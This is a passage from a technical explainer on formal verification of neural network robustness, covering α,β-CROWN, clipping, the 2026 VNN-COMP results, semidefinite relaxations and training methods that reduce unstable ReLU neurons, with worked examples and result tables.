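α,β-CROWN replaces the linear programs with CROWN's backward method, which needs mostly matrix multiplications. Graphics processors do these quickly and can bound many parts of the region in parallel. Ladner and colleagues describe its main components.

The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts by gradient ascent to raise the bound. CROWN sets them by a fixed rule. The β refers to multipliers that bring the conditions of each split into the bound. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 where neuron 1 is off. The box alone gives a lower bound of −2 on −x₁ − x₂. Adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression anywhere in that part, so a lower bound on the new expression is also valid for the original. With β = 1, the two terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.

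The verifier can also add cutting planes, such as the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 from the last section. These inequalities hold for every real input but exclude some impossible neuron values that the relaxation allows. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can compute tight limits and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

Recomputing every hidden neuron's limits after each split takes too long on large networks, so verifiers usually keep the limits from the start of the search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a cheaper way to update them: use the linear bounds already computed to cut away inputs that cannot be counterexamples. Applied to the example, their method works as follows:

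1. The first bound on the whole region is m ≥ 0.5 − x₁, so a counterexample needs x₁ ≥ 0.5.
2. On the smaller box, with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, both hidden neurons receive between −0.5 and 2, instead of between −2 and 2.
3. Their upper lines drop to 0.8z + 0.4, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 1.6x₁ − 0.8, which is never below 0.1.

The example is now proved without any splits. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that such an update takes 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the bounds. Their more precise version keeps the cut itself instead of shrinking the box. One round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten steps took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. In the best cases, clipping removed 96% of the parts the search would otherwise have examined.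 By the doubling argument above, this is equivalent to removing only about five levels from a search in which every part must split.

A verifier can also split the input box. This works well for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. Image classifiers have thousands, so their verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes, set by whoever proposed the problem. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related problems) gets 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with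 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

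α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its team had added clipping that year and reported that it more than halved the running time on one group of control problems.

Vibecheck came second in 2026, less than 3% behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known methods, including triangles with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it.

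SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then tries fast bounds, without splitting, so comparing it with other tools indicates how much the search contributes. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 problems, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. Those three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017.

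NeuralSAT solved 89% of the problems on a text-classification benchmark but scored zero because it received 86 penalties for wrong answers. Other errors may go unnoticed. On a benchmark of 200 problems for vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which their attack found a counterexample, so few of the remaining problems could reveal an unsound proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt its perfect result.

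### Why a success rate is not a certified accuracy

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track's problems, but this does not mean that it can prove 94% of images robust. Counterexamples count as successes too. On one benchmark of 180 problems for small image classifiers, it solved 152, or 84%, of which 127 were counterexamples. It proved robustness in only 25 cases, or 14%.

The proposers also choose which problems to include. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark (photographs in 100 classes), they left out images that plain CROWN could prove robust, to make the set harder, so SuperSimple proved none of the 200 problems. α,β-CROWN proved 127. Another benchmark uses networks rewritten into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons, and a third uses images selected by how long α,β-CROWN took on them.

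The choice of images in a benchmark can greatly change the share proved robust. Suppose fast bounds prove 600 of 1,000 test images and a full search proves another 200. Certified accuracy is 80%, but in a benchmark drawn only from the 400 images that fast bounds could not prove, the full search would prove about 50%. Removing images with known counterexamples raises the proved share.

Small, selected sets are practical for the competition because its rules limit each benchmark to six hours, enough for 216 problems at 100 seconds each. A full test set of 10,000 images, at up to 100 seconds per image, could take more than eleven days on one machine.

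## Finding out why an ordinary network's inputs stay unproved

A verifier can fail to prove an input robust for three reasons: the input has a counterexample within the radius, the input is robust but the relaxation is too loose to show it, or the search would have reached an answer with more time. The remedy depends on the reason. An input with a counterexample requires a different network or a smaller radius, a loose relaxation requires a tighter one, and a search that ran out of time may need only a faster machine.

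### Running the diagnosis

The simplest procedure runs three tools in order of cost, each on the inputs that the cheaper ones left open:

1. Attack every correctly classified input, with many steps and several restarts. If the attack succeeds, the input is fragile. If it fails, record the lowest margin it reached.
2. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin. If it is negative, record it.
3. Run branch and bound with a time limit. If it times out, record the lowest bound among the parts still open, and how that bound changed during the run.

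The true minimum margin lies between the verifier's bound and the lowest margin the attack finds, so the gap between these two numbers is the first thing to check. If the attack gets the margin down to 3 and the fast bound is −40, the relaxation is probably very loose. A weak attack can also leave a wide gap, so it makes sense to try a second attack before attributing the gap to the verifier. If the numbers are 0.05 and −0.1, the input is close to the edge of robustness, and a short search will often determine whether it is robust.

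*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) plots this pair of numbers for random MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The two numbers were nearly equal with a tighter relaxation but far apart with linear relaxations, and many of CROWN's bounds fell outside the chart.

If the search finds a proof, the input was robust and the fast bound was too loose. If it times out while the lowest open bound is still rising steadily, more time will probably help. If that bound has hardly moved, a tighter relaxation is a better option, because doubling the time adds only about one more level of splits. With 20 unstable neurons there are at most about a million on-off patterns, so a timeout would be surprising, but with 2,000, whether the search finishes in time depends on how early the bounds succeed. Loose bounds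 and lack of time overlap as causes, since a tighter bound shortens the search and a longer search makes up for a loose bound.

### A network with 200 hidden neurons

Salman and colleagues ran all these tools on small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They computed the greedy bounds with Wong and Kolter's fast backward method, which belongs to the same family as CROWN. For the best layer-wise relaxation, they solved the triangle linear programs exactly, including those that compute each hidden neuron's limits. For the search, they used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and allowed it an hour per image.

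They report upper and lower limits on the error. Subtracting these from one another shows how much each tool contributed:

| Training | ε | Misclassified | Broken | Proved by greedy bounds | Added by best relaxation | Added by search | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 8.11% | 64.89% | 8.70% | 12.93% | 3.32% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 18.38% | 24.15% | 10.15% | 17.03% | 28.24% |
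| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 51.32% | 0.61% | 1.44% | 3.91% | 40.67% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 12.92% | 28.66% | 9.75% | 27.22% | 18.12% |
| On a verifier's bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 10.36% | 81.68% | 1.08% | 2.79% | 0% |

At ε = 0.05, the ordinary network, which has only 200 hidden neurons, misclassifies 2.05% of the images. PGD finds adversarial examples for another 51.32%, so no verifier can prove more than 46.63% robust. Greedy bounds prove 0.61%, the best relaxation proves 2.05%, and an hour of search per image proves 5.96%, or about one in eight of the images that withstood the attack.

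On this network, the solver found no counterexamples that PGD had missed. This is only weak evidence that the undecided images are robust, because the solver timed out on most of the images that PGD had not broken. On the network trained on a bound, the solver finished every image and found counterexamples that PGD had missed for 1.06% of the test set.

The same ordinary network is much easier to verify at ε = 0.02, about five brightness steps instead of thirteen. Greedy bounds prove 64.89% of the images, and only 3.32% are undecided after the search. Of the 35.11% that greedy bounds leave unproved, 10.16 points are misclassified or broken images and 21.63 points are robust images that better tools can prove. From the smaller radius to the larger, attack accuracy falls by about half, from 89.94% to 46.63%, while the share that greedy bounds prove falls by a factor of 100. A verifier that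 proves very few images at one radius can therefore still prove most images at a smaller one.

The two networks at ε = 0.1 resist PGD almost equally well, with accuracy under attack of 84.14% for the adversarially trained network and 86.61% for the one trained on a bound. Greedy bounds prove 28.66% of the images on the adversarially trained network and 81.68% on the other. Most of that difference must come from how easy the networks are to bound, because the adversarially trained network could still be almost as robust as the other. After the search, its true robust accuracy is known to be between 65.63% and 83.75%, compared with exactly 85.55% for the network trained on a bound.

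Salman and colleagues also compared radii, using ten images for each network. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the relaxations could prove. After training on a bound, the ratio was below 1.5. Untrained networks with random weights had gaps similar to those of the trained ones, so ordinary training seems to leave the looseness in place rather than create it.

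### The convex relaxation barrier

Many verifiers replace the activation functions of each layer with a convex set containing their graph, using separate limits for each neuron. IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all work this way. No verifier of this kind can prove more than the best layer-wise relaxation allows, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. On ReLU networks, that best relaxation is the triangle linear program with the tightest neuron limits that the triangle relaxation can provide.

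Working with the dual problem does not get round this. In the dual, the verifier looks for multipliers that prove a bound instead of looking for the worst neuron values. Some earlier verifiers used the dual, and a few of them started from the original network without relaxing it first. But Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLUs and most other common activation functions, the best bound from the dual of the original problem is the same as the best bound from the triangles.

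On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, moving from greedy bounds to the barrier added 9.75 points, and the search then added another 27.22. Tightening a layer-wise relaxation is therefore a worse use of effort than using a method outside that family. The sources of looseness described earlier suggest which method to use. If the looseness comes from bounding a layer's neurons separately, a verifier can bound them jointly or use a semidefinite relaxation. If it comes from unstable neurons, the verifier can split them. If it has built up through earlier layers, the verifier can tighten those layers' limits again after each split, as clipping does.

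### What a semidefinite relaxation adds

A semidefinite relaxation keeps track of products of neuron values, which a linear program can't. It starts from the fact that the output a and input z of a ReLU satisfy a(a − z) = 0, because the output is either zero or equal to the input. In the two-neuron example, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, adding the equations for both neurons and rearranging gives

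(a₁ + a₂ − x₁)² + (a₁ − a₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂²

The right-hand side is at most 2ε², and the second square cannot be negative. So a₁ + a₂ is at most x₁ + √2 ε, which is at most 2.414ε, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2.414ε. At ε = 1 this lower bound is 0.086, whereas the triangles gave −0.5. Because the semidefinite bound is positive, it proves the input robust without any splitting.

A verifier has to find such combinations automatically. It gives each condition a multiplier, adds everything to the margin, and checks whether the result is a constant plus a sum of squares. It does this check using the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, a number that measures how far a quadratic expression can fall below zero. The products also link neurons within a layer, which is why the barrier doesn't apply. However, Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite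 one when a layer has only one neuron.

The main difficulty is size. For n neurons, the standard solvers need memory in proportion to n⁴, which Dathathri and colleagues put at about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. Their own method never stores the matrix:

1. Compute limits for every neuron with a fast method such as CROWN.
2. Choose non-negative multipliers and estimate the smallest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication costs about as much as a few passes through the network.
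3. Correct the bound by the size of any negative eigenvalue, so that it is valid whatever the multipliers are.
4. Improve the multipliers by gradient steps, up to 150,000 of them for CIFAR-10.
5. Compute the eigenvalue exactly at the end, so that the final bound doesn't rest on an estimate. This takes about five minutes on a convolutional network, compared with a fraction of a second for the estimate.

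They tested it on networks not trained for verification. Most had adversarial training, but one is the ordinary network from the table above. The two larger architectures, CNN-A and CNN-B, are convolutional and have about 10,000 and 20,000 neurons respectively.

| Network | Training | ε | Linear relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 hidden neurons | ordinary | 0.05 | 1.8% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
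| MNIST, 200 hidden neurons | adversarial | 0.1 | 33.2% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, CNN-A | adversarial | 0.3 | 0.2% | 43.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | adversarial | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | adversarial | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

An hour of search had proved 5.96% of the test set robust and left 40.67% undecided. In the first row, the semidefinite relaxation proved 28.0% of a sample of 500 images, so more than half of the undecided images were robust, though the search had failed to prove it.

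The third row is the clearest case of the tool causing a low certified share. At least 87.8% of the MNIST images were robust on CNN-A at ε = 0.1, but the linear relaxation alone certified only 0.4%. Someone who ran only that relaxation might have concluded that the network was robust on almost none of them.

In the same study, Dathathri and colleagues report that mixed-integer search proved 34.4% of inputs robust for the adversarially trained network with 200 hidden neurons. That figure appears to be the 34.37% error rate from Salman and colleagues, copied as if it were the proved share. The proved share was 65.63%, so the semidefinite relaxation improved on it by about 14 points, not 45.

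Dathathri and colleagues also checked whether the remaining gap came from the relaxation or from stopping the solver early. On ten images, with a network small enough for a standard solver, the exact semidefinite bound differed from the margin PGD reached by 0.80 on average. Their faster method added another 0.10 to this gap, so more solver time would have helped little. Replacing the interval limits on the hidden neurons with CROWN's tighter ones helped much more, raising the proved share on this network from 83.0% to 91.2%. Accuracy under attack was 93.4%.

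Using one graphics processor, the method took up to 15 minutes per image on the small networks and up to 3 hours on the convolutional ones. At 3 hours each, 500 images would take two months, although most finished sooner. The bounds also loosen as networks grow. On CIFAR-10, the gap between attack accuracy and the proved share was 14 points for CNN-A and 31 for CNN-B, and it widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) estimates that the computation needed by two other kinds of semidefinite solver grows roughly with the cube of the network's size, and describes them as impractical for medium-sized networks.

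### What later verifiers prove on the same networks

Since 2021, most of the progress has come from searching faster with looser bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced β-CROWN, the search method behind α,β-CROWN, compares verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems for each network and an hour per problem. On the first network, an older verifier that solved a linear program for each part examined about 1,000 parts per problem, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 parts per problem in an average of 118 seconds, roughly 4,000 times as many parts per second, and timed out on 3%.

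Computing many loose bounds worked better in this comparison than computing fewer tight ones. A third verifier, also run on a graphics processor, used a tighter relaxation than the triangle. It needed only about 12,000 parts per problem, but it took 382 seconds and timed out on 7% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and three of its successors on the networks from the semidefinite study. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which here come from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives its own from combinations of neuron states that the search has already ruled out. Clip-and-Verify adds clipping, and the table shows its results when combined with BICCOS. The times in brackets are averages over the images that each verifier proved.

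| Network | ε | Semidefinite | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A, adversarial | 0.3 | 43.4% | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.0% (6.4 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, adversarial | 2/255 | 39.6% | 45.5% (5.3 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 48.5% (3.9 s) | 48.5% (3.1 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, mixed | 2/255 | 39.6% | 42.0% (4.0 s) | 47.5% (10.5 s) | 48.0% (9.0 s) | 48.0% (7.5 s) | 53.0% |
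| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, adversarial | 2/255 | 32.8% | 47.0% (8.3 s) | 49.5% (12.2 s) | 51.0% (10.8 s) | 51.5% (7.7 s) | 65.0% |

"Mixed" means that half of the training loss came from attacked images and half from unaltered ones. The semidefinite results come from a different sample of images, so small differences between that column and the others mean little. The later scores for these networks are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests a sample of about 200 images. If so, the difference between 49.5% and 51.5% is four images.

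Even so, the improvement on CNN-B is far too large to be a sampling effect. The proved share rose from 32.8% to 51.5%, and the typical time fell from hours to seconds. These times exclude images on which the verifier stopped without an answer, so a full run takes longer per image. On the two adversarially trained CNN-A networks, only 0.5% of the MNIST images and 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images remain undecided, compared with 13.5% on CNN-B, so these verifiers also do worse on the larger network.

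The differences between the columns roughly show how much multi-neuron relaxations contribute. Cutting planes constrain several neurons jointly, so they get past the barrier in the same way as k-ReLU and its successor PRIMA. Adding them to β-CROWN's search raised the share of inputs proved robust by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, and by up to 5 points on MNIST. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from the search itself over a single linear relaxation.

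Results are similar on oval22, a competition benchmark of 30 problems. Zhou and colleagues list 19 proofs for MN-BaB, a verifier that combines a multi-neuron relaxation with branch and bound, and 20 for β-CROWN. BICCOS proved 25, and adding clipping raised that to 27. No verifier could prove more than 29. The comparison with MN-BaB is rough because its result comes from the 2022 competition and was obtained on different hardware.

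### A tighter relaxation that works only on tiny networks so far

The semidefinite bound in the two-neuron example was 0.086, below the true minimum of 0.5, because the relaxation requires its conditions to hold only on average over a mixture of values. In the worst mixture at ε = 1, x₁ is always 1, while x₂ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. When x₂ is 1, the first neuron receives 2 and returns 1.71, and the second receives 0 and returns 0.71. When x₂ is −1, the two neurons swap inputs and outputs. No real ReLU returns these values for these inputs. The relaxation allows this mixture because, for each neuron, a(a − z) is −0.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so it averages zero as required.

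A ReLU's output a is never below its input z, so a − z is never negative. In each of the mixture's two cases, a − z is −0.29 for one neuron and 0.71 for the other. Each neuron's average over the two cases is positive, which satisfies the semidefinite relaxation. The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires the average product of the two neurons' a − z values to be non-negative. That product is −0.21 in both cases, so this relaxation excludes the mixture and gives a tighter bound.

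Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights, mostly with two inputs and a single hidden layer. It gave the exact minimum in all but two cases, while the ordinary semidefinite bound became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. But a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each, so they used a compressed form of the problem, which is much faster to solve but can stop at a suboptimal solution. Such a result is not a valid lower bound until a separate calculation certifies it, and in their tests that calculation was a semidefinite program as large as the original. They leave open whether the relaxation remains exact on larger, trained networks, and it can't yet be used on classifiers with thousands of neurons.

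### How much is the network and how much the tool

The results above roughly divide the inputs that a linear relaxation leaves unproved into three groups. For some, the network itself fails, because it misclassifies the input or an attack breaks it. For others, a stronger verifier succeeds, which shows that the relaxation was too loose. The rest are still undecided.

| Network | ε | Proved by linear relaxation | Misclassified or broken | Proved only by stronger tools | Undecided |
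|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 neurons, ordinary | 0.02 | 73.6% | 10.2% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| MNIST, 200 neurons, ordinary | 0.05 | 1.8% | 53.4% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MNIST, 200 neurons, adversarial | 0.1 | 33.2% | 16.0% | 46.0% | 4.8% |
| MNIST, CNN-A, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 87.4% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, adversarial | 2/255 | 5.8% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, adversarial | 2/255 | 2.2% | 35.0% | 49.3% | 13.5% |

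The CIFAR-10 rows combine figures from different samples and may be off by several points, but the split between causes is still clear enough to act on. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, slightly over half of the unproved images are ones on which the network itself fails, and at least a quarter are unproved because the relaxation is too loose. At larger radii, the network's own failures explain almost all the unproved images. The ordinary digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues attacked at ε = 0.3 kept an accuracy of only 6.4%, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. A better verifier helps most on adversarially trained networks. On CNN-A for MNIST, it proves nearly nine-tenths of what the linear relaxation missed.

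The network also affects how many inputs a relaxation leaves unproved. Dathathri and colleagues trained two copies of CNN-A on CIFAR-10, one with attacks of size 2.2/255 and the other with attacks of size 4.4/255, and tested both at 2/255. The copies are about equally robust at that size. The best verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested prove robustness for 48.5% of the images on each copy, with upper limits of 50.0% and 49.5%. A linear relaxation proves it for 5.8% on the first copy and 38.9% on the second. Training with the larger attacks made the same amount of robustness far easier to prove, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 68.7% to 56.4%.

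## Training that keeps neurons from switching

The smallest change to training that makes a network easier to verify is to add a term to the ordinary or adversarial loss. This term grows with the size of the weights or with the number of unstable neurons, each of which can double the work of an exact search.

### What a stable neuron gains and costs

In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, each hidden neuron receives a value between −2 and 2, so both are unstable. Adding 2 to each sum keeps both neurons on throughout the region. Raising the constant in the margin from 2.5 to 6.5 keeps the margin at the original input the same:

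a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2), m = 6.5 − a₁ − a₂

Since both neurons are always on, m = 2.5 − 2x₁. The verifier needs no triangles, and its lower bound rises from −0.5 to the exact minimum, 0.5. The true minimum was also 0.5 before the shift, so the shift made the input easier to prove robust without making it more robust.

The drawback is that the margin is now linear on the region. In the original network, with x₁ = 0, the margin falls from 2.5 to 1.5 whether x₂ moves up to 1 or down to −1. A linear function can't fall in both directions, and the shifted network's output doesn't depend on x₂. A classifier whose decision boundary has to bend near an image needs some neurons that switch there.

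The shift does not improve the IBP bound. Each neuron now returns between 0 and 4, so the lower bound is still 6.5 − 8 = −1.5. IBP does not account for the cancellation of x₂, whether or not the neurons can switch. If we instead subtracted 2 from each sum and left the margin's constant at 2.5, both neurons would be off and IBP would be exact, but the margin would be 2.5 for every input in the region.

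Some training methods shift neurons this way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, describe bias shaping, a technique from *Training for Verification* that changes the constants of unstable neurons during training. The resulting proofs apply only to the changed network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) avoids this by leaving the network unchanged and looking for neurons that become stable within each part of the search.

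### The ReLU-stability penalty

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, start from adversarial training and add a penalty for every neuron, based on the lower and upper limits l and u of its input:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If both limits have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If one limit is far below zero and the other far above, the penalty is close to 1. Counting unstable neurons instead would not work, because the count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights and so doesn't indicate how to adjust them.

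The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which never misses an unstable neuron but counts some stable ones as unstable, so training penalises those too. In the last hidden layer of one MNIST network, the exact verifier found 32 unstable neurons on average, while plain interval arithmetic counted 70. Xiao and colleagues reduced the interval count to 43 by multiplying the weight matrices together wherever a neuron is always on, so that opposite contributions cancel. On the shifted example, this would give the exact bound of 0.5.

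A weakness of the formula is that tanh flattens out. The penalty responds about fifty times less to a change in u when the limits are −2 and 2 than when they are −1 and 1, so it mostly affects neurons that are already close to stable. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, instead uses the smaller of −l and u for each unstable neuron, and zero for stable ones. This is the distance the neuron would have to shift to become stable, which is 2 when the limits are −2 and 2. Its slope doesn't shrink as the limits move further from zero.

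Xiao and colleagues also made the network sparser in three ways:

- ℓ₁ regularisation adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which drives many weights towards zero.
- Weight pruning sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.
- ReLU pruning replaces a neuron with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a straight line if it is off for fewer than 10%.

They tested these steps on a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, using the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above. The upper limit is either the accuracy under attack or the share of images for which the verifier found no counterexample, whichever is lower.

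| Training | Unstable neurons | Solving time | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 19.00% | 95.04% |
| + ℓ₁ regularisation | 505 | 22.0 s | 99.00% | 82.17% | 95.25% |
| + weight pruning | 503 | 11.7 s | 98.99% | 89.13% | 94.93% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 6.4 s | 98.94% | 91.58% | 94.45% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.5 s | 98.68% | 94.33% | 94.38% |

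The first row covers only 100 images, with an hour for each, because verification was slow. Most of the gain in certified accuracy came from ℓ₁ regularisation, which lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points. Weight pruning barely changed the number of unstable neurons but halved the solving time, since fewer non-zero weights make each linear program smaller.

The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster, not counting the time the verifier spends computing each neuron's limits beforehand. With that time included, the average time per image fell about threefold, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

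### Easier to prove or more robust

The upper limit helps to tell whether certified accuracy rose because the network is more robust or because fewer images are undecided. Here are the results of Xiao and colleagues without and with the stability penalty, with sparsity and pruning in both cases:

| Data and ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Unstable neurons | Certified accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
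| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 278 → 101 | 91.58% → 94.33% | 94.45% → 94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 161 → 102 | 77.99% → 80.68% | 83.83% → 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 360 → 234 | 45.53% → 45.93% | 50.23% → 47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 666 → 54 | 7.09% → 20.27% | 31.28% → 22.74% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the upper limit hardly moved, so the gain came almost entirely from a fall in the undecided share. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy nearly tripled, but the upper limit fell by 8.5 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 10. The network's true robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28% without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 22.74% with it. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust while making its robustness much easier to prove. At 2/255, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy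 by only 0.4 points.

Testing only with an attack would have missed part of this. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy under PGD rose slightly with the penalty, from 91.64% to 92.05%, while the verifier's counterexamples lowered the upper limit by two points.

### Consistency without bounds

Liu and colleagues encourage stability without computing any limits. They call a neuron consistent between an image x and an altered copy x′ if its input has the same sign for both. Their training loss is

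loss(x) − β · min C(x, x′), over all x′ in the region

where C counts the consistent neurons and β sets the weight of the term. A search like PGD looks for the altered copy that makes the most neurons switch.

The count is a step function, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth measure. For each layer, they take the cosine similarity of the two lists of neuron inputs, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. They give smaller layers more weight and add a term that penalises changes in the network's output. The similarity can stay close to 1 even when a neuron switches. For example, it is 0.9998 for the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), although the second neuron has switched. A neuron that is consistent at a single altered copy may also still switch elsewhere in the region.

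The method can still greatly increase certified accuracy. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, then tried to verify 1,000 images at ε = 0.2 with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds per image. Adding the consistency term during the first half of training raised the stable share of neurons from 10.0% to 80.6% and certified accuracy from 0.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Accuracy under attack was nearly unchanged, rising from 95.5% to 95.9%, so most of the gain in certified accuracy probably comes from easier proofs.

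On a network with less than a tenth as many parameters, the same combination reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 92.6% and certified accuracy from 71.3% to 59.5%, which suggests that a small network needs most of its switching neurons.

The comparisons with other methods are less convincing. At ε = 0.3, Liu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 47.4% and 60.1% for their method on two small MNIST networks, and 3.9% and 7.0% for the ReLU-stability penalty. But Xiao and colleagues had already reached 80.68% with that penalty and 77.99% without it, at the same radius and on a network with the same number of neurons. Sparsity and pruning may explain much of the difference. Combining consistency with the stability penalty raised the certified accuracy of the better of Liu and colleagues' two networks to 79.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 95.4%, compared with 97.33% for Xiao and colleagues'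 network.

Liu and colleagues also beat SABR, a certified training method, by 100% to 22% on 50 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. But their SABR network was probably badly trained, since it was only 89.25% accurate on unaltered images, while Xiao and colleagues list certified training results with about 99% accuracy on such images at that radius.

### Whether fewer unstable neurons cause more proofs

Varying β on a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 gives a direct test. Liu and colleagues verified 50 images for each setting.

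| β | Stable neurons | Mean time per image | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 44.4 s | 76.0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 45.4 s | 72.2% | 22% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 39.9 s | 70.0% | 34% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 71.8% | 23.7 s | 67.1% | 32% | 52.5% |
| 9 | 74.3% | 19.4 s | 66.0% | 32% | 52.5% |

Accuracy under attack rises from almost nothing at β = 0 to 49.1% at β = 1, so a more robust network accounts for much of the early gain. From β = 3 to β = 9, the stable share rises by 13 points. This added stability halves verification time but lowers accuracy by four points, and the number of proofs goes from 17 to 16.

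The share of stable neurons is also a poor predictor of how many inputs a verifier can prove robust when training methods differ. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.2, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues left 66.1% of neurons stable and gave a certified accuracy of 71.3%. TRADES, an adversarial method that penalises changes in the output, left only 27.7% stable but reached 85.6%. This is partly because the TRADES network withstood more attacks, but the verifier also proved robustness for a larger share of the images on which attacks failed, about 89% compared with 80%.

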